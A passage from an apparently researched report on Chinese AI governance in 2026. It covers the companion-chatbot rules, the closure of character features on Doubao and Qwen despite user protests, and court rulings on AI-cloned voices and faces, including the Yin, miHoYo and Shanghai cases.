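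The bias also affects how fast companies seem to react. When a product changes within a day, the link to the complaint is obvious. If the change comes eight months later, the company may present it as a routine update, and reporters will have moved on. Companies can also fix faults quietly to avoid admitting them, which causes some error in the other direction. But fame probably matters more. Pan had a large audience and Zhao's name alone could make a lawsuit trend, whereas Baicai's case became known largely because her treatment was so striking.

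Hongguo's complaint log would be a better starting point for estimating how often complaints succeed, because it includes people whose cases never reached the news. But its 60% rate is for complaints about copied likenesses, where people have a clear legal right, and the company itself decides which complaints to uphold. A researcher with access to the log could compare how long famous and unknown people waited, and check whether complaints that spread on Weibo were answered faster. The log would still leave out anyone who never discovered that a drama had used their face, which is more likely to happen to unknown people because they don't have fans to tell them.

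## Companion chatbots removed under new rules despite users' protests

Most people who complained in the cases above wanted a company to restrict or repair a product, but in July 2026 users of Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most popular chatbots, protested because the companies were removing a feature. It let people create a character with its own name, personality and way of speaking, and some users had come to treat theirs as a partner or a stand-in for a dead relative. Both companies closed the feature by 15 July, the day new national rules on such services took effect, and the protests did not bring it back.

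### What the companion rules require

The CAC and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* on 10 April 2026. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to offer the public in mainland China sustained emotional interaction, such as comfort or companionship. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. A homework helper could therefore lose its exemption if it starts providing teenagers with ongoing emotional support.

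Under Article 8, a company may not indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. If it notices signs of dependence, it must show the user a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI. It must also give all users a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly, so a character that begged the user to stay would break the rule.

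The rules are strictest for minors, who are not allowed virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other human-like service. Companies must identify minors and move them to a special mode where guardians can block particular characters, limit spending and receive safety alerts.

The rules also require chatbots to try to calm users who show extreme distress and encourage them to seek help. If there are clear signs of suicide, self-harm or a major financial loss, the company must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It therefore has to collect those contact details when people register.

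A company must send the provincial cyberspace office a security assessment when it launches a companion service, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) that these duties add to the existing rules on algorithm filing, labels and generative AI.

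### How the draft changed

The CAC's draft (2025) was open for comment from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. Some duties became lighter in the final version and others heavier:

| Subject | Draft | Final rules | Change for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any human-like service that interacts emotionally with users | Only sustained emotional interaction, with a list of exempt uses | Lighter |
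| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's explicit consent | Banned | Heavier |
| User who states a plan for suicide | A human takes over the chat | The company intervenes, but no human has to take over | Lighter |
| Training models on users' chats | Only with the user's separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information | Lighter |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings instead of a ban | Lighter |
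| Chat records | Users can delete them | Users can copy or delete them | Heavier |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers | Heavier |

The CAC did not publish the comments, but experts had publicly criticised several provisions that it later softened. In early January Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, wrote in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, called the consent requirement for training data a prime candidate for softening. Almost all Chinese AI companies train on users' chats, and existing standards let them do so unless the user opts out.

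Singer and Sheehan also report that Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, objected to the human takeover because a suicidal user who believes a conversation is private might react badly when a stranger suddenly appears in it. Companies also had a financial reason to oppose the clause, since staffing such a service would have been expensive.

The lighter duties fit the pattern of the 2023 generative AI measures, where objections from companies and experts also led to a looser final text. The CAC drafted the companion rules alone but issued them with four other bodies, including the industry ministry, and those bodies may also have pushed for lighter duties. The origin of the heavier duties is less clear. Brussee found no case up to 2023 in which ordinary users' comments made an AI rule stricter. The ban on virtual partners for minors could be the first, but it could equally have come from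 another ministry, a school or the CAC itself.

The final text left the central term vague. In the law journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the rules still need better definitions and should state more clearly which companies they cover. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable people only by age, and argue that mental condition should be considered too.

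While the rules were still a draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft China's technical standards, had proposed a test for emotional interaction. A dialogue would count if it met two of three conditions: the system was actively detecting the user's emotions, the results affected its replies, and it answered in a structured, empathetic style. An ordinary assistant that notices a user is upset and replies more gently could meet that test, so a company running a general chatbot had good reason to worry about whether the rules would cover it.

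### Three companies close the feature

Tencent's Yuanbao removed its custom characters on 30 June. Doubao notified its users on the evening of 3 July, and Qwen followed the next morning. *Are we human?* (Wency Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen set a date of 10 July for human-like and user-made characters and 15 July for its remaining agent functions. Doubao's users had 12 days' notice, while users of Qwen's human-like characters had six.

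The apps called these characters "agents", though they didn't shop or make bookings for users as some AI agents do. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) describes them as chatbots for role-play, language learning and writing exercises. IT之家 reported in *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) that each Doubao agent had a separate memory of its conversations. A user could therefore lose two years of conversation history along with the character.

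Doubao let users view and save their records until 15 October, after which the records would no longer be available in the app. Qwen told users to copy or export anything important before the closure because they would lose access afterwards, according to 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026). The companion rules give users the right to copy their chats and require companies to announce a closure in advance where possible. Those requirements took effect five days after the date Qwen set for closing its human-like characters.

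It is unclear how many people lost a companion. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Doubao had over 8 million agents and 26 million monthly users in May 2024. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, but ByteDance had not released a newer count of agents. Many agents were probably abandoned experiments or study aids, so even a current count would not show how many people had formed an attachment.

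In its notice, ByteDance directed users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang, which China Daily called Catbox. It was one of the three ByteDance products regulators had warned about in April. Maoxiang's servers are not connected to Doubao's, and users doubted that a character they moved there would be the one they knew.

### Whether the rules required removal

The companion rules do not ban custom characters for adults. ByteDance evidently understood this, because it kept Maoxiang open and invited Doubao's users to create new characters there. Yicai's *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (2026) adds that people could still build human-like characters on Coze, another ByteDance product. The closures also went further than the rules by removing tutors and other characters that might have qualified for an exemption.

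The rules still gave companies strong reasons to close the feature. An industry source told Yicai that users had made so many different characters that the main apps could not review them all to the regulator's standard. The rules provided for supervision based on risk, but by early July the authorities had not published the detailed standards. A company that kept the feature would have had to guess which characters counted as companions, then identify the minors among its users and collect emergency contacts.

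The fines are very unlikely to have worried ByteDance or Alibaba, since even the maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) is trivial for either. But the authorities can also order a company to stop registering new users or stop providing the service. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, such an order could cost far more than the characters were worth. Putting companions in a separate app limits the damage if a regulator intervenes. The observer whom Ma and Zhang interviewed suggested that low revenue may also have made the decision easier.

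Officials may also have asked for the closures privately. 羊城晚报 reports that Shanghai's cyberspace office had briefed nearly 100 major platforms on the new rules, urging them to verify minors' ages and prevent emotional dependence. But Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are based in three other cities, so a request from one local office would not explain why all three acted. The central CAC could have contacted them all, but a shared deadline is enough to explain the timing. TMTPost's *豆包、千问，挥刀砍向数字生命* (2026) also concludes that Doubao and Qwen acted early to avoid compliance trouble.

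The evidence suggests that companies removed their companion features because the rules had made them risky and expensive to keep. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the biggest platforms shut their features while smaller companion apps kept running. Removing the feature would have put the smaller apps out of business.

Moving companions to a specialist app does not necessarily protect children. Maoxiang's minor mode offers only four characters, all of them teachers or study helpers, according to a Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security. But the app's privacy policy of 15 July provided only that the company "may" require age verification, and otherwise relied largely on users or guardians to turn the mode on. A child can also register with an adult's identity or phone number. If many of Doubao's younger users moved to Maoxiang and got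 past these checks, the closure may have sent them to a product built entirely around companionship.

### Grief, petitions and no reversal

Sixth Tone interviewed Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate student who had spent two years talking to a character based on Scaramouche, from the video game *Genshin Impact*, sometimes for more than five hours a day. She credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt and said the platform's decision had "effectively ended our relationship". She accepted that ByteDance had business and legal reasons for the decision but objected to its abruptness.

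Another user, surnamed Chen, had modelled her character on an ex-boyfriend and uploaded recordings of his voice. They exchanged more than 35,000 messages. She told Sixth Tone that the chats had become an addiction and made it harder for her to move on, which are harms the rules aim to prevent. Yet after the closure she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, tried Maoxiang and paid another platform to recreate the character. None of the replacements felt the same, and she would still pay to have the original back.

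Her copy of her ex-boyfriend also shows that users' interests can clash with those of the people their chatbots imitate. Sixth Tone does not report whether he agreed to the use of his voice.

Other users posted memorials. A woman in Tianjin wrote about an "AI husband" who had encouraged her for two years, according to ChinaTechNews' *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that people also protested the loss of their chat histories. Some protesters told Yicai that the companies could charge for the feature, or check users' identities to keep minors out, instead of closing it for everyone.

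Just Security reports that some parents of young children were relieved by the closures, and that some Weibo users regarded them as a sensible way to cut costs and comply with the law. No published survey shows how common each view was, and people who had lost a companion chatbot had much more reason to post than people who had never used one.

None of the three companies is known to have restored the feature by early December 2026. ByteDance had offered Doubao users three months to save their records in its original notice, before the protests began, so this was not a concession to them. A doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship told Sixth Tone that platforms should at least help users mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. She preferred better regulation to outright bans.

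### What prompted the rules

China had restricted minors' use of video games for years before companion chatbots became popular, and Singer and Sheehan see the companion rules as an extension of that policy to AI. They also point to American lawsuits. Chinese policy experts often cited the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the app Character.AI. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body added dependence on human-like AI to the risks listed in an influential safety framework. The CAC published its draft three months later.

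There is less evidence of incidents within China. Jia and Long wrote that extreme incidents reported in the media had made regulation more urgent, but did not say where the incidents happened. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February that China had not yet had an incident as highly publicised as the American cases. But regulators had already summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a Chinese companion app, in 2025.

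Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by a Chinese research centre. More than 20% said they would rather talk only to AI than to other people. The survey cannot show whether AI made them withdraw or whether lonely children were more likely to turn to it. Xinhua does not say whether the percentage covers everyone surveyed or only the 60% or so who had used AI.

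Psychologists quoted by state media argued, plausibly, that a child who talks mainly to a chatbot gets little practice at handling disagreement, because the chatbot is always available, patient and agreeable. But Xinhua published these warnings on the day the rules took effect, when it was explaining a decision already made. The safety framework and the discussions of the Florida case came before the draft, so they are better evidence of what prompted it.

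It is unclear whether pressure from parents influenced the chatbot rules. Chen and Xu argue that parental demand helped produce China's limits on games and videos, and many parents may have wanted similar limits on chatbots. But reports of parents' relief date from after the closures, and there is no public count of their complaints from before the draft rules.

### Protection and control

The argument that the rules protect people is strongest for minors and for users in crisis. Companies can make more money if users stay longer, and a lonely person may struggle to notice that a character has learned to keep them talking. Chen's account shows that an adult can recognise an addiction and still not want to stop. The state also left adults free to have AI partners and encouraged companion services for the elderly, which suggests that its aim was not simply to end private attachments.

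Other parts of the text give reason to suspect that the rules are a means of control. Article 8 lists threats to state power, "historical nihilism" (the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past) and breaches of socialist core values before it mentions suicide or dependence. People tell companion chatbots things they would never post on Weibo, and a company that watches for distress must in some way monitor those conversations. It must also be ready to call an adult user's emergency contact.

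Similar political limits already applied to all public chatbots in China, so their presence here is weak evidence of why the CAC wanted a new rule. The final rules also require somewhat less monitoring than the draft, which told companies to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. Companies must now identify risks and act on signs of dependence they discover. Both versions forbid companies from passing chat records to third parties unless the law allows it or the user agrees. The legal exception could cover requests from the police.

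A third objection is that the rules were meant to protect users but may be the wrong remedy. Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that officials should find ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. Removing a character does nothing about the loneliness that made it attractive. Users who move to a smaller app may also get weaker safeguards than a large company would have provided.

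### Whose wishes counted

The companion rules are a difficult case for authoritarian responsiveness. They would count as even partly responsive only if parents or others had asked for them, and the evidence for that is poor. The clearest public demand came from users who wanted to keep their characters, and it had no visible effect. The state seems to have acted on what experts and officials thought was good for people, which doesn't require much public input.

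The timing also worked against the users. Comments on the draft closed in January, when nothing in it threatened adults' characters on Doubao or Qwen. Most users had no reason to object until July, three months after the CAC issued the final text. Companies and their lawyers could see much earlier which clauses would cost the companies money, so even a consultation that welcomed everyone's comments would have favoured companies.

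The protesters also had less leverage than the volunteers who reported polluting factories. Doubao's users could not point to a rule ByteDance had broken by closing a feature, and they were asking it to accept more legal risk. Like Wuhan's taxi drivers, they wanted a decision reversed, but they were too scattered to pose the same threat of unrest.

The protests persuaded neither the companies nor the state, even though the law left room for a compromise such as an adults-only version. Angry users can usually threaten to leave for a competitor, but ByteDance was already sending these users to another app and would keep their business if they chose Maoxiang.

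## Court judgments on cloned voices and copied faces

Someone whose voice or face a company has copied can cite a legal right, unlike Doubao's users. Since 2024, Chinese courts have been working out what such a person must prove.

In *论声音权益的法律保护模式*, the law professor Wang Liming (2024) explains that the Civil Code's one sentence on voices creates a protected interest, not a separate right. In 2023 a Chengdu court awarded 30,000 yuan to a plaintiff because a game developer had copied recordings of the plaintiff's lines from a screen drama without permission. But a cloned voice can say sentences its owner never spoke, so there may be no matching recording to compare it with.

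### Yin and the five companies

Yin, a voice artist, had recorded audiobooks for a media company, according to Rödl & Partner's *Court ruling in China* (2024). She later found her voice in other people's works on several popular apps and traced it to a text-to-speech product. She had never agreed to an AI version of her voice, and she sued five companies in the Beijing Internet Court, which ruled on 23 April 2024.

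| Defendant | Its part in the chain | Had to apologise? | Had to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media company | Owned the recordings and supplied them | No | Yes |
| Software company | Made the AI voice and sold it | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud platform operator | Ran the platform where the voice was on sale | No | No |
| Technology company | Ordered the voice on the app operator's behalf | No | No |
| App operator | Offered the voice to its own users | Yes | No |

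The media company held the copyright in the recordings. It had allowed the software company to use, copy and modify them for commercial purposes, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025). The companies argued that this permission covered the cloning. The judges disagreed, because owning a recording does not include the right to let others make an AI version of the speaker's voice. Under the Civil Code, a photographer who owns the copyright in a portrait likewise needs the sitter's consent to publish it.

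The judges also had to decide whether the AI voice was recognisably Yin's. Recognition by people in the relevant field can be enough, according to Caixin's *Court Rules a Person Has Rights Over Use of Their AI-Synthesized Voice* (2024). The software company had built the voice using only one of Yin's recordings. The judges compared the two voices in court and found the timbre, intonation and pronunciation highly consistent. They concluded that an ordinary listener would think of Yin, although the court's published summary mentions no test with actual listeners.

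Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan, but the court put her loss at 250,000, taking into account the price of similar products and how often people had played this one, WIPO reports. The media company and the software company had to pay because they were at fault for using her voice without permission. The app operator had bought the product at a reasonable price and had reason to think the seller had her consent, so it owed no damages. It still had to apologise because it had used her voice. The cloud platform operator and the technology company were not at fault either, and Yin had not asked them for an apology.

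The AI voice was already off the market by the time of the judgment, so the court did not order anyone to stop. It is unclear whether the lawsuit prompted the removal. There is no sign that Yin later licensed her voice to any of the companies.

### What the top court added

In May 2025 the Supreme People's Court included Yin's case in a set of typical cases for the Civil Code's fifth anniversary. The selection showed judges elsewhere how the top court wanted them to read one sentence in the code, though it changed nothing for Yin. National Law Review compares the "typical case" label, which is not binding, to an American court marking a decision as precedent.

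Two points in the top court's summary are especially useful to later claimants. The court repeated that recognition by "the public within a certain range" is enough, so a performer does not have to be famous. It also said all five companies had infringed Yin's rights, though only two had to pay. A company that buys a cloned voice in good faith may therefore avoid damages but should not expect to keep using the voice.

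### The voice called Meng Shuai

A Chengdu court rejected a similar claim in December 2024, after Yin's judgment but before it was selected as a typical case. A professional voice actor had sued over "Meng Shuai", an AI voice in an app, because he thought it sounded like him. Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property law firm, describes him as well established in advertising, audiobooks and corporate videos but not a celebrity.

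The actor submitted four voiceprint reports that put the similarity between 88% and 95%. The company submitted two that put it at about 65% and 63%. It said it had trained its model on open-source or licensed recordings and had not cloned any individual. The judges listened to both voices and heard a resemblance, but did not think the general public would connect the AI voice with the actor. They gave no weight to the voiceprint reports. They added that, without proof of infringement, he had to tolerate some similarity between voices. He did not appeal. The company was free to keep offering the voice and is not known to have obtained a licence afterwards.

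The source of the voice best explains the different results. The judges in Yin's case knew that the software company had used only her recordings, while the Chengdu judges did not know whether the company in their case had used the actor's recordings at all.

Whether a voice is identifiable should not depend on whose recordings a company used, because listeners can recognise a voice without knowing how it was made. But knowing the source makes a judge's decision much easier. If a company trains a model only on Yin's recordings and the result sounds like Yin, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. A model trained on many speakers may sound like someone whose recordings the company never used. If courts ruled for everyone in that position, each of them would gain some control over other people's voices.

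The two courts also differed on who had to recognize the voice. Under the Beijing test, the Chengdu actor could have relied on the advertisers and production companies that hire him, who know his voice far better than the public does. He might have won under that test, but the unknown source would still have been a problem.

Marks & Clerk reports criticism that the Chengdu court left the plaintiff to prove something only the company could know, because it never made the company disclose its training data. This objection is persuasive. Marks & Clerk also regrets that the judges set aside the voiceprint evidence, but that decision is easier to defend, because the two sides' reports were more than 20 percentage points apart and neither figure shows whether a listener would recognise him.

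### Who must explain where a voice came from

A later Shanghai case concerned disclosure. In early 2025 a friend asked a voice actor whether she had recorded an internet company's advertisement, which congratulated prize winners in a voice like hers. Shanghai Observer (2026), in *当AI“说”出你的声音，该怎么证明被侵权了？*, calls her by the pseudonym Wang Lin. She had never spoken those words. The company admitted that its AI had generated the voice, but said that the employees responsible had left and that nobody could now identify the recordings it was based on.

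More than ten judges and judicial assistants met to discuss the evidence in August 2025. Some wanted to dismiss the claim because Wang had no direct proof. Others thought judges could compare voices by ear, as they compare faces by eye, and that a large platform should have to explain its own product. Everyone could hear the resemblance, but trained voice actors can imitate many other voices, so listening alone could be unreliable. More than two thirds favoured a forensic test.

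The laboratory had never handled a dispute over an AI voice and did not say whether the voice in this case came from Wang. It compared the AI voice with hers on 28 measurements of formants, the vocal tract resonances that help give a voice its timbre. On 24 of them, the AI voice was within 10% of hers.

The judges then borrowed a two-step approach from copyright law. Wang showed that the company could have obtained her voice, because she had published her work online, and that the AI voice closely resembled her own. The company then had to explain where the voice came from, and blaming former employees was not enough. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, according to 看看新闻's *配音员声音被AI“偷”走，上海首例AI合成声音侵权案终审宣判* (2026).

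Under this approach, the Chengdu actor would have had a much better chance. The company would have had to produce records of the open-source or licensed recordings it said it had used. The Shanghai ruling does not overturn the Chengdu one, but the Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions, issued three weeks before the appeal judgment, also support claims over recognisable voices made from someone's recordings without consent.

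Under this approach, an honest company that has lost its records could be liable for a coincidental resemblance. The appeal judge, Wu Dan, told Shanghai Observer that courts would not expect companies to check vast quantities of general data without limit, but she did expect them to keep records of where recordings came from and what their licences allowed.

Wang received 50,000 yuan of the 300,000 she had claimed. The appeal court noted that the company had used the voice only briefly, to announce steps in a promotion, and that Wang had a small following online. Her modest fame reduced the damages but did not defeat her claim, though it might have in Chengdu. The brief use suggests that the company had withdrawn the voice before the judgment.

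### Recognition by a few people

A person can win damages over an AI-altered picture even if few people would recognize her in it. In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court published eight AI cases, which National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) translates. In one, Sun, a member of a photography chat group, used AI to turn the profile picture of another member, Cheng, into a scantily clad anime figure and posted it in the group. Cheng won an apology and damages for distress. The judges found that the group's members could identify her from the shape of the face, the pose and the conversation around the picture, although hardly anyone else could.

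A promotional video used lecture footage of an education and parenting expert surnamed Li, combined with a cloned voice, to sell books on family education. The court found that Li's reputation in that field made viewers more likely to connect the voice with Li. It held the bookseller liable together with the streamer who had posted the video, because the bookseller had commissioned the promotion and could have checked whether Li had agreed. The bookseller had to apologise and pay damages.

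Under these rulings, whether a person is identifiable depends on who hears or sees the copy and the context in which it appears. Clients, fans or colleagues may easily recognize a cloned voice that a stranger would not, especially when it is paired with the speaker's picture or used to discuss the speaker's usual subject.

### A face replaced by another face

In another of the eight cases, the claimant did not meet the identifiability test, but a different law helped. Liao, a blogger with a large following, made short videos in traditional Chinese style. The operator of a face-swapping app turned some of them into templates without permission. Users paid to replace Liao's face with another, keeping the original make-up, hairstyle, clothes, movements and lighting.

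The court found no infringement of Liao's portrait rights. Viewers of the finished template saw someone else's face, and the clothes and lighting were not inseparable from Liao as a person. The judges accepted that a distinctive body part, voice or movement can sometimes identify someone, but thought nothing left in these templates identified Liao.

The court still found that the company had infringed Liao's rights over personal information. To replace a face, the company's software had to analyse the original and combine some of its features and expressions with the new picture. That counted as processing Liao's personal information, and Liao had not consented. The company was liable even though another firm supplied the face-swapping technology. The court ordered it to apologise in writing and pay compensation for distress. The judges added that a claim over the creative work in the videos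 belonged to whoever held the rights in them.

Portrait rights depended on what viewers could see in the result. Because the personal information claim depended on what the company had done with the original, that kind of claim may help people whose features are no longer recognizable after blending. It might also have suited the Chengdu actor, whose recordings could count as personal information, but he would still have had to show that the company had used them. Zhao Liying's pending suit over blended faces may depend on what viewers can see in the result.

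The reported order against the face-swapping company does not mention withdrawing the templates or the app.

### A celebrity as an AI companion

A well-known public figure named He sued the developer of a bookkeeping app that let users create an AI companion and choose its name, picture and relationship to them. Many users based their companion on He. They uploaded photographs and taught the character how to talk, and the app could then send He's pictures and flirtatious lines during a chat.

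The court rejected the developer's argument that it only provided the technology, and held it liable for the content as well as for its own design decisions. The court found that the developer had done much more than store users' uploads. Its algorithms sorted the characters by relationship and recommended the virtual He to other users. It also organised users to supply and review material that made the character more lifelike.

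The character was easily identifiable as He because it used He's real name and pictures. The harder question was whether the copy infringed more than He's rights to that name and those pictures. The judges decided that it did, because users could assign the character an intimate relationship with them and have what felt like a real conversation. This violated He's dignity and personal freedom, which the Civil Code protects under general personality rights. The developer had to apologise publicly and compensate He for financial loss and distress. It appealed but later withdrew.

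The ruling also matters for AI companions based on private people, such as the one that Chen, a Doubao user, modelled on her ex-boyfriend. The ex-boyfriend could argue that using his voice required his consent. But his claim against the platform would be weaker than He's if the platform had only provided the tools and had not recommended the character to others.

The court's summary does not record whether the developer removed the virtual He. The published order covers only the apology and damages, so it is weak evidence that the judgment changed how the app worked.

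### miHoYo's claim over game characters

The largest award went to a company, miHoYo, rather than a performer. miHoYo, which makes the video game *Genshin Impact*, found that a voice-changing app was selling imitations of 63 of its characters' voices. Users who bought a voice pack could speak as the character in live chats. 快科技's *米哈游《原神》角色声音被盗获赔75万！上海首例AI声音仿冒案宣判* (2026) reports that, according to miHoYo's legal department, the packs cost 19 to 59 yuan each and people had used one of them up to 1.92 million times.

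On 30 June 2026 the Pudong New Area People's Court in Shanghai ordered the app's operator to stop and to pay miHoYo 750,000 yuan (about $112,000). miHoYo had asked for 5 million yuan (Zotomayor, 2026, *AI voice service ordered to pay miHoYo $112K*).

The award rested on copyright and unfair competition law, not personality rights. The operator had infringed copyright by using the characters' pictures and the game's animations to promote the packs. Selling the voices was unfair competition. Players had come to recognise the game by them, so the judges treated them as a commercial sign, much like a brand name. The operator had also adapted the characters' pictures as icons for the packs and offered samples of the original dialogue, so customers could easily think that miHoYo had approved the product. The judges did not protect the voices as copyright works. A New York court had also dismissed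 copyright claims over AI output that mimicked voices, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025).

The operator admitted training its model on about a minute of a character's audio, mixed with other material, but argued that only the voice actors could claim rights in the voices. One of the judges, Xu Hongtao, answered this argument in an interview with China National Radio (2026), *“克隆”游戏《原神》角色声音被判罚 AI变声服务如何越了界？*. He said that a game company usually designs a character before an actor voices it, and that miHoYo's actors had transferred the economic rights in their performances by contract.

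The miHoYo judgment is consistent with Yin's case. The media company in Yin's case tried to grant a permission that only Yin could give, whereas miHoYo was stopping a competitor from trading on its game's reputation. The judgment does not establish that miHoYo could clone its own actors' voices without their consent. In *米哈游诉AI变声软件判赔75万元，律师：角色声音可作商业标识* (吴, 2026), the Shanghai lawyer Li Zhenwu said the actors could still bring their own claims over the same model.

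A performer has to show that listeners recognise her, while miHoYo had to show that customers would connect the product with its game. An actor who voices a famous character in a tone quite unlike her own might therefore fail her test even if the company easily passes its own. The award in this case went to miHoYo. Xu sees the two kinds of protection as complementary because stopping cheap copies also protects actors' work, which may be true of their future work.

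The sum is also modest per character, at just under 12,000 yuan including miHoYo's legal costs and the copyright claim. According to *上海首例涉AI声音仿冒不正当竞争案* (The Paper, 2026), the app offered more than 500 voice packs, and the court counted only revenue from the disputed ones. The order did not prevent the operator from selling the others. The operator dropped its appeal after the two sides reached an agreement, but no report mentions a licence for the characters' voices.

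### What happened to each product

| Case | Legal ground | Result | The product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin | Voice | 250,000 yuan and apologies | Withdrawn before judgment |
| "Meng Shuai" | Voice | Claim dismissed | Operator free to keep it |
| Wang Lin | Voice | 50,000 yuan | Used briefly, apparently withdrawn before judgment |
| Liao | Portrait failed, personal information succeeded | Apology and damages | No withdrawal reported |
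| He | Name, portrait, dignity and freedom | Apology and damages | No withdrawal reported |
| miHoYo | Copyright and unfair competition | 750,000 yuan | 63 voices ordered off sale, app allowed to continue |

None of the six disputes is known to have led to a licence. The judgments mostly concern one voice or face within a larger product, so a company can usually comply by removing that voice or face. miHoYo's case is the only one with a reported order to stop, but even there Xu said that copying general vocal styles was lawful and that AI voice-changing businesses could continue.

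### Which claimants reach the public record

Claimants won at least partly in all eight cases in the Beijing Internet Court's collection, but the court chose which cases to publish. Its summaries often leave out the damages.

*科技法治典型案例集*, a collection from a Beijing Party office, shows how such a selection can work. The office gathered cases with help from courts, prosecutors, regulators and professional bodies, and experts then picked 46 that dealt with difficult legal questions about technology. This is a sensible way to teach judges how to handle new problems, but it is likely to leave out routine claims that fail for lack of evidence, which teach judges little, and disputes that the parties settle, which may leave no judgment to publish.

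The published cases therefore cannot show how often people win, how much they usually receive or how many give up. Even Wang Lin hesitated to continue until the court explained why it wanted an expensive forensic test. She lived outside Shanghai and had to pay for the test upfront.

Most of the known winners also had unusual advantages. They were performers or public figures with recordings and pictures online, and some could show a market price for their work. Cheng was closer to an ordinary user, but she knew who had made the pictures and from which photograph. Someone who has never published a recording would struggle even with the first step of the Shanghai approach, showing that the company could have obtained her voice.

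## How much pressure lawsuits put on AI companies

A company that wants to offer a cloned voice can pay the speaker for permission, or use the voice anyway and risk a lawsuit. That risk depends on what claimants have to prove, how much courts award and how many people sue. Until 2026, judges decided what claimants had to prove case by case, and courts in Beijing and Chengdu disagreed about who has to be able to recognise the voice. On 7 September, the Supreme People's Court issued its 2026 Opinions to make rulings more consistent.

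The Opinions are a policy document that guides courts in applying existing law, according to the lawyer Sarah Zhao in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. They are neither a statute nor a formal judicial interpretation, so a judge who follows them still has to base the ruling on the Civil Code or another statute. Lower courts will probably follow them anyway, because the court that wrote them supervises all the others.

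AI companies contributed to the drafting of the Opinions. In its introduction, the court credits central government bodies, AI industry representatives and academics with helping, but does not mention performers or consumers, except perhaps as part of society at large.

### How judges decide who was at fault

The Opinions make fault liability the default when someone uses AI to infringe another person's rights. Judges depart from it only where a statute clearly requires the defendant to prove it was careful or holds the defendant liable regardless of fault. People's Daily reports that the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation with heavy liability while the industry is young.

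To assess fault, judges consider where people use the AI system, how autonomously it works, how transparent it is and how much harm it could do. They also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. If a user caused the harm, judges consider how far that user could foresee and control it. The Opinions do not rank these factors, so two judges could reach different conclusions about fault from the same facts.

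The default rule that claimants must prove fault matters most when they seek money. In Yin's case, the app operator had to apologise for using her voice even though it was not at fault. The Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault when a company's handling of personal data causes harm, which helps claimants like Liao, whose videos were turned into face-swapping templates.

The Opinions support claims over recognisable cloned voices, but they generally allow developers to train models on lawfully public personal information, within reasonable limits, unless the person has expressly refused. If the training would significantly affect someone's rights, the developer must get any consent the law requires. These clauses suggest that training a model on a public podcast may be lawful, but that selling a recognisable copy of the host's voice is not.

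### When a provider has to act

A chatbot or image generator can also produce copied or defamatory content without its provider intending it. Under the Opinions, the provider is liable for the resulting harm if it does not promptly stop generating the content after the victim notifies it. The notice must include initial evidence and the sender's real identity. Users who deliberately write prompts to produce infringing content are liable themselves. After a notice, the provider may also have to block those prompts, and it can share the users' liability if it does nothing.

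Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, told CCTV News that providers cannot predict every prompt or check every output in advance. But they can act once they know about a particular problem. The drafters borrowed this approach from the "safe harbour" rule for online platforms, according to People's Court Daily, the court's newspaper.

The safe harbour has an exception, which Chinese lawyers call the "red flag" rule. A platform that knows or should know about an infringement must act without waiting for a notice. The Opinions contain no separate clause on this, but the court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, said judges could still apply the exception to AI companies.

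The notice rule puts little burden on careful providers, but it leaves victims to find the copies themselves. It should not protect a company that deliberately chooses a voice and clones it, because that company knows about the copying without being notified.

The Opinions explain how victims who cannot wait for a judgment can seek injunctions under the Civil Code in AI cases. China Youth Daily reports that a woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video could ask the court to order the person spreading it to stop and the AI provider to take action. A voice actor who has lost a few jobs may struggle to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm, since money can make up for most of her loss.

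### Evidence and the open copyright questions

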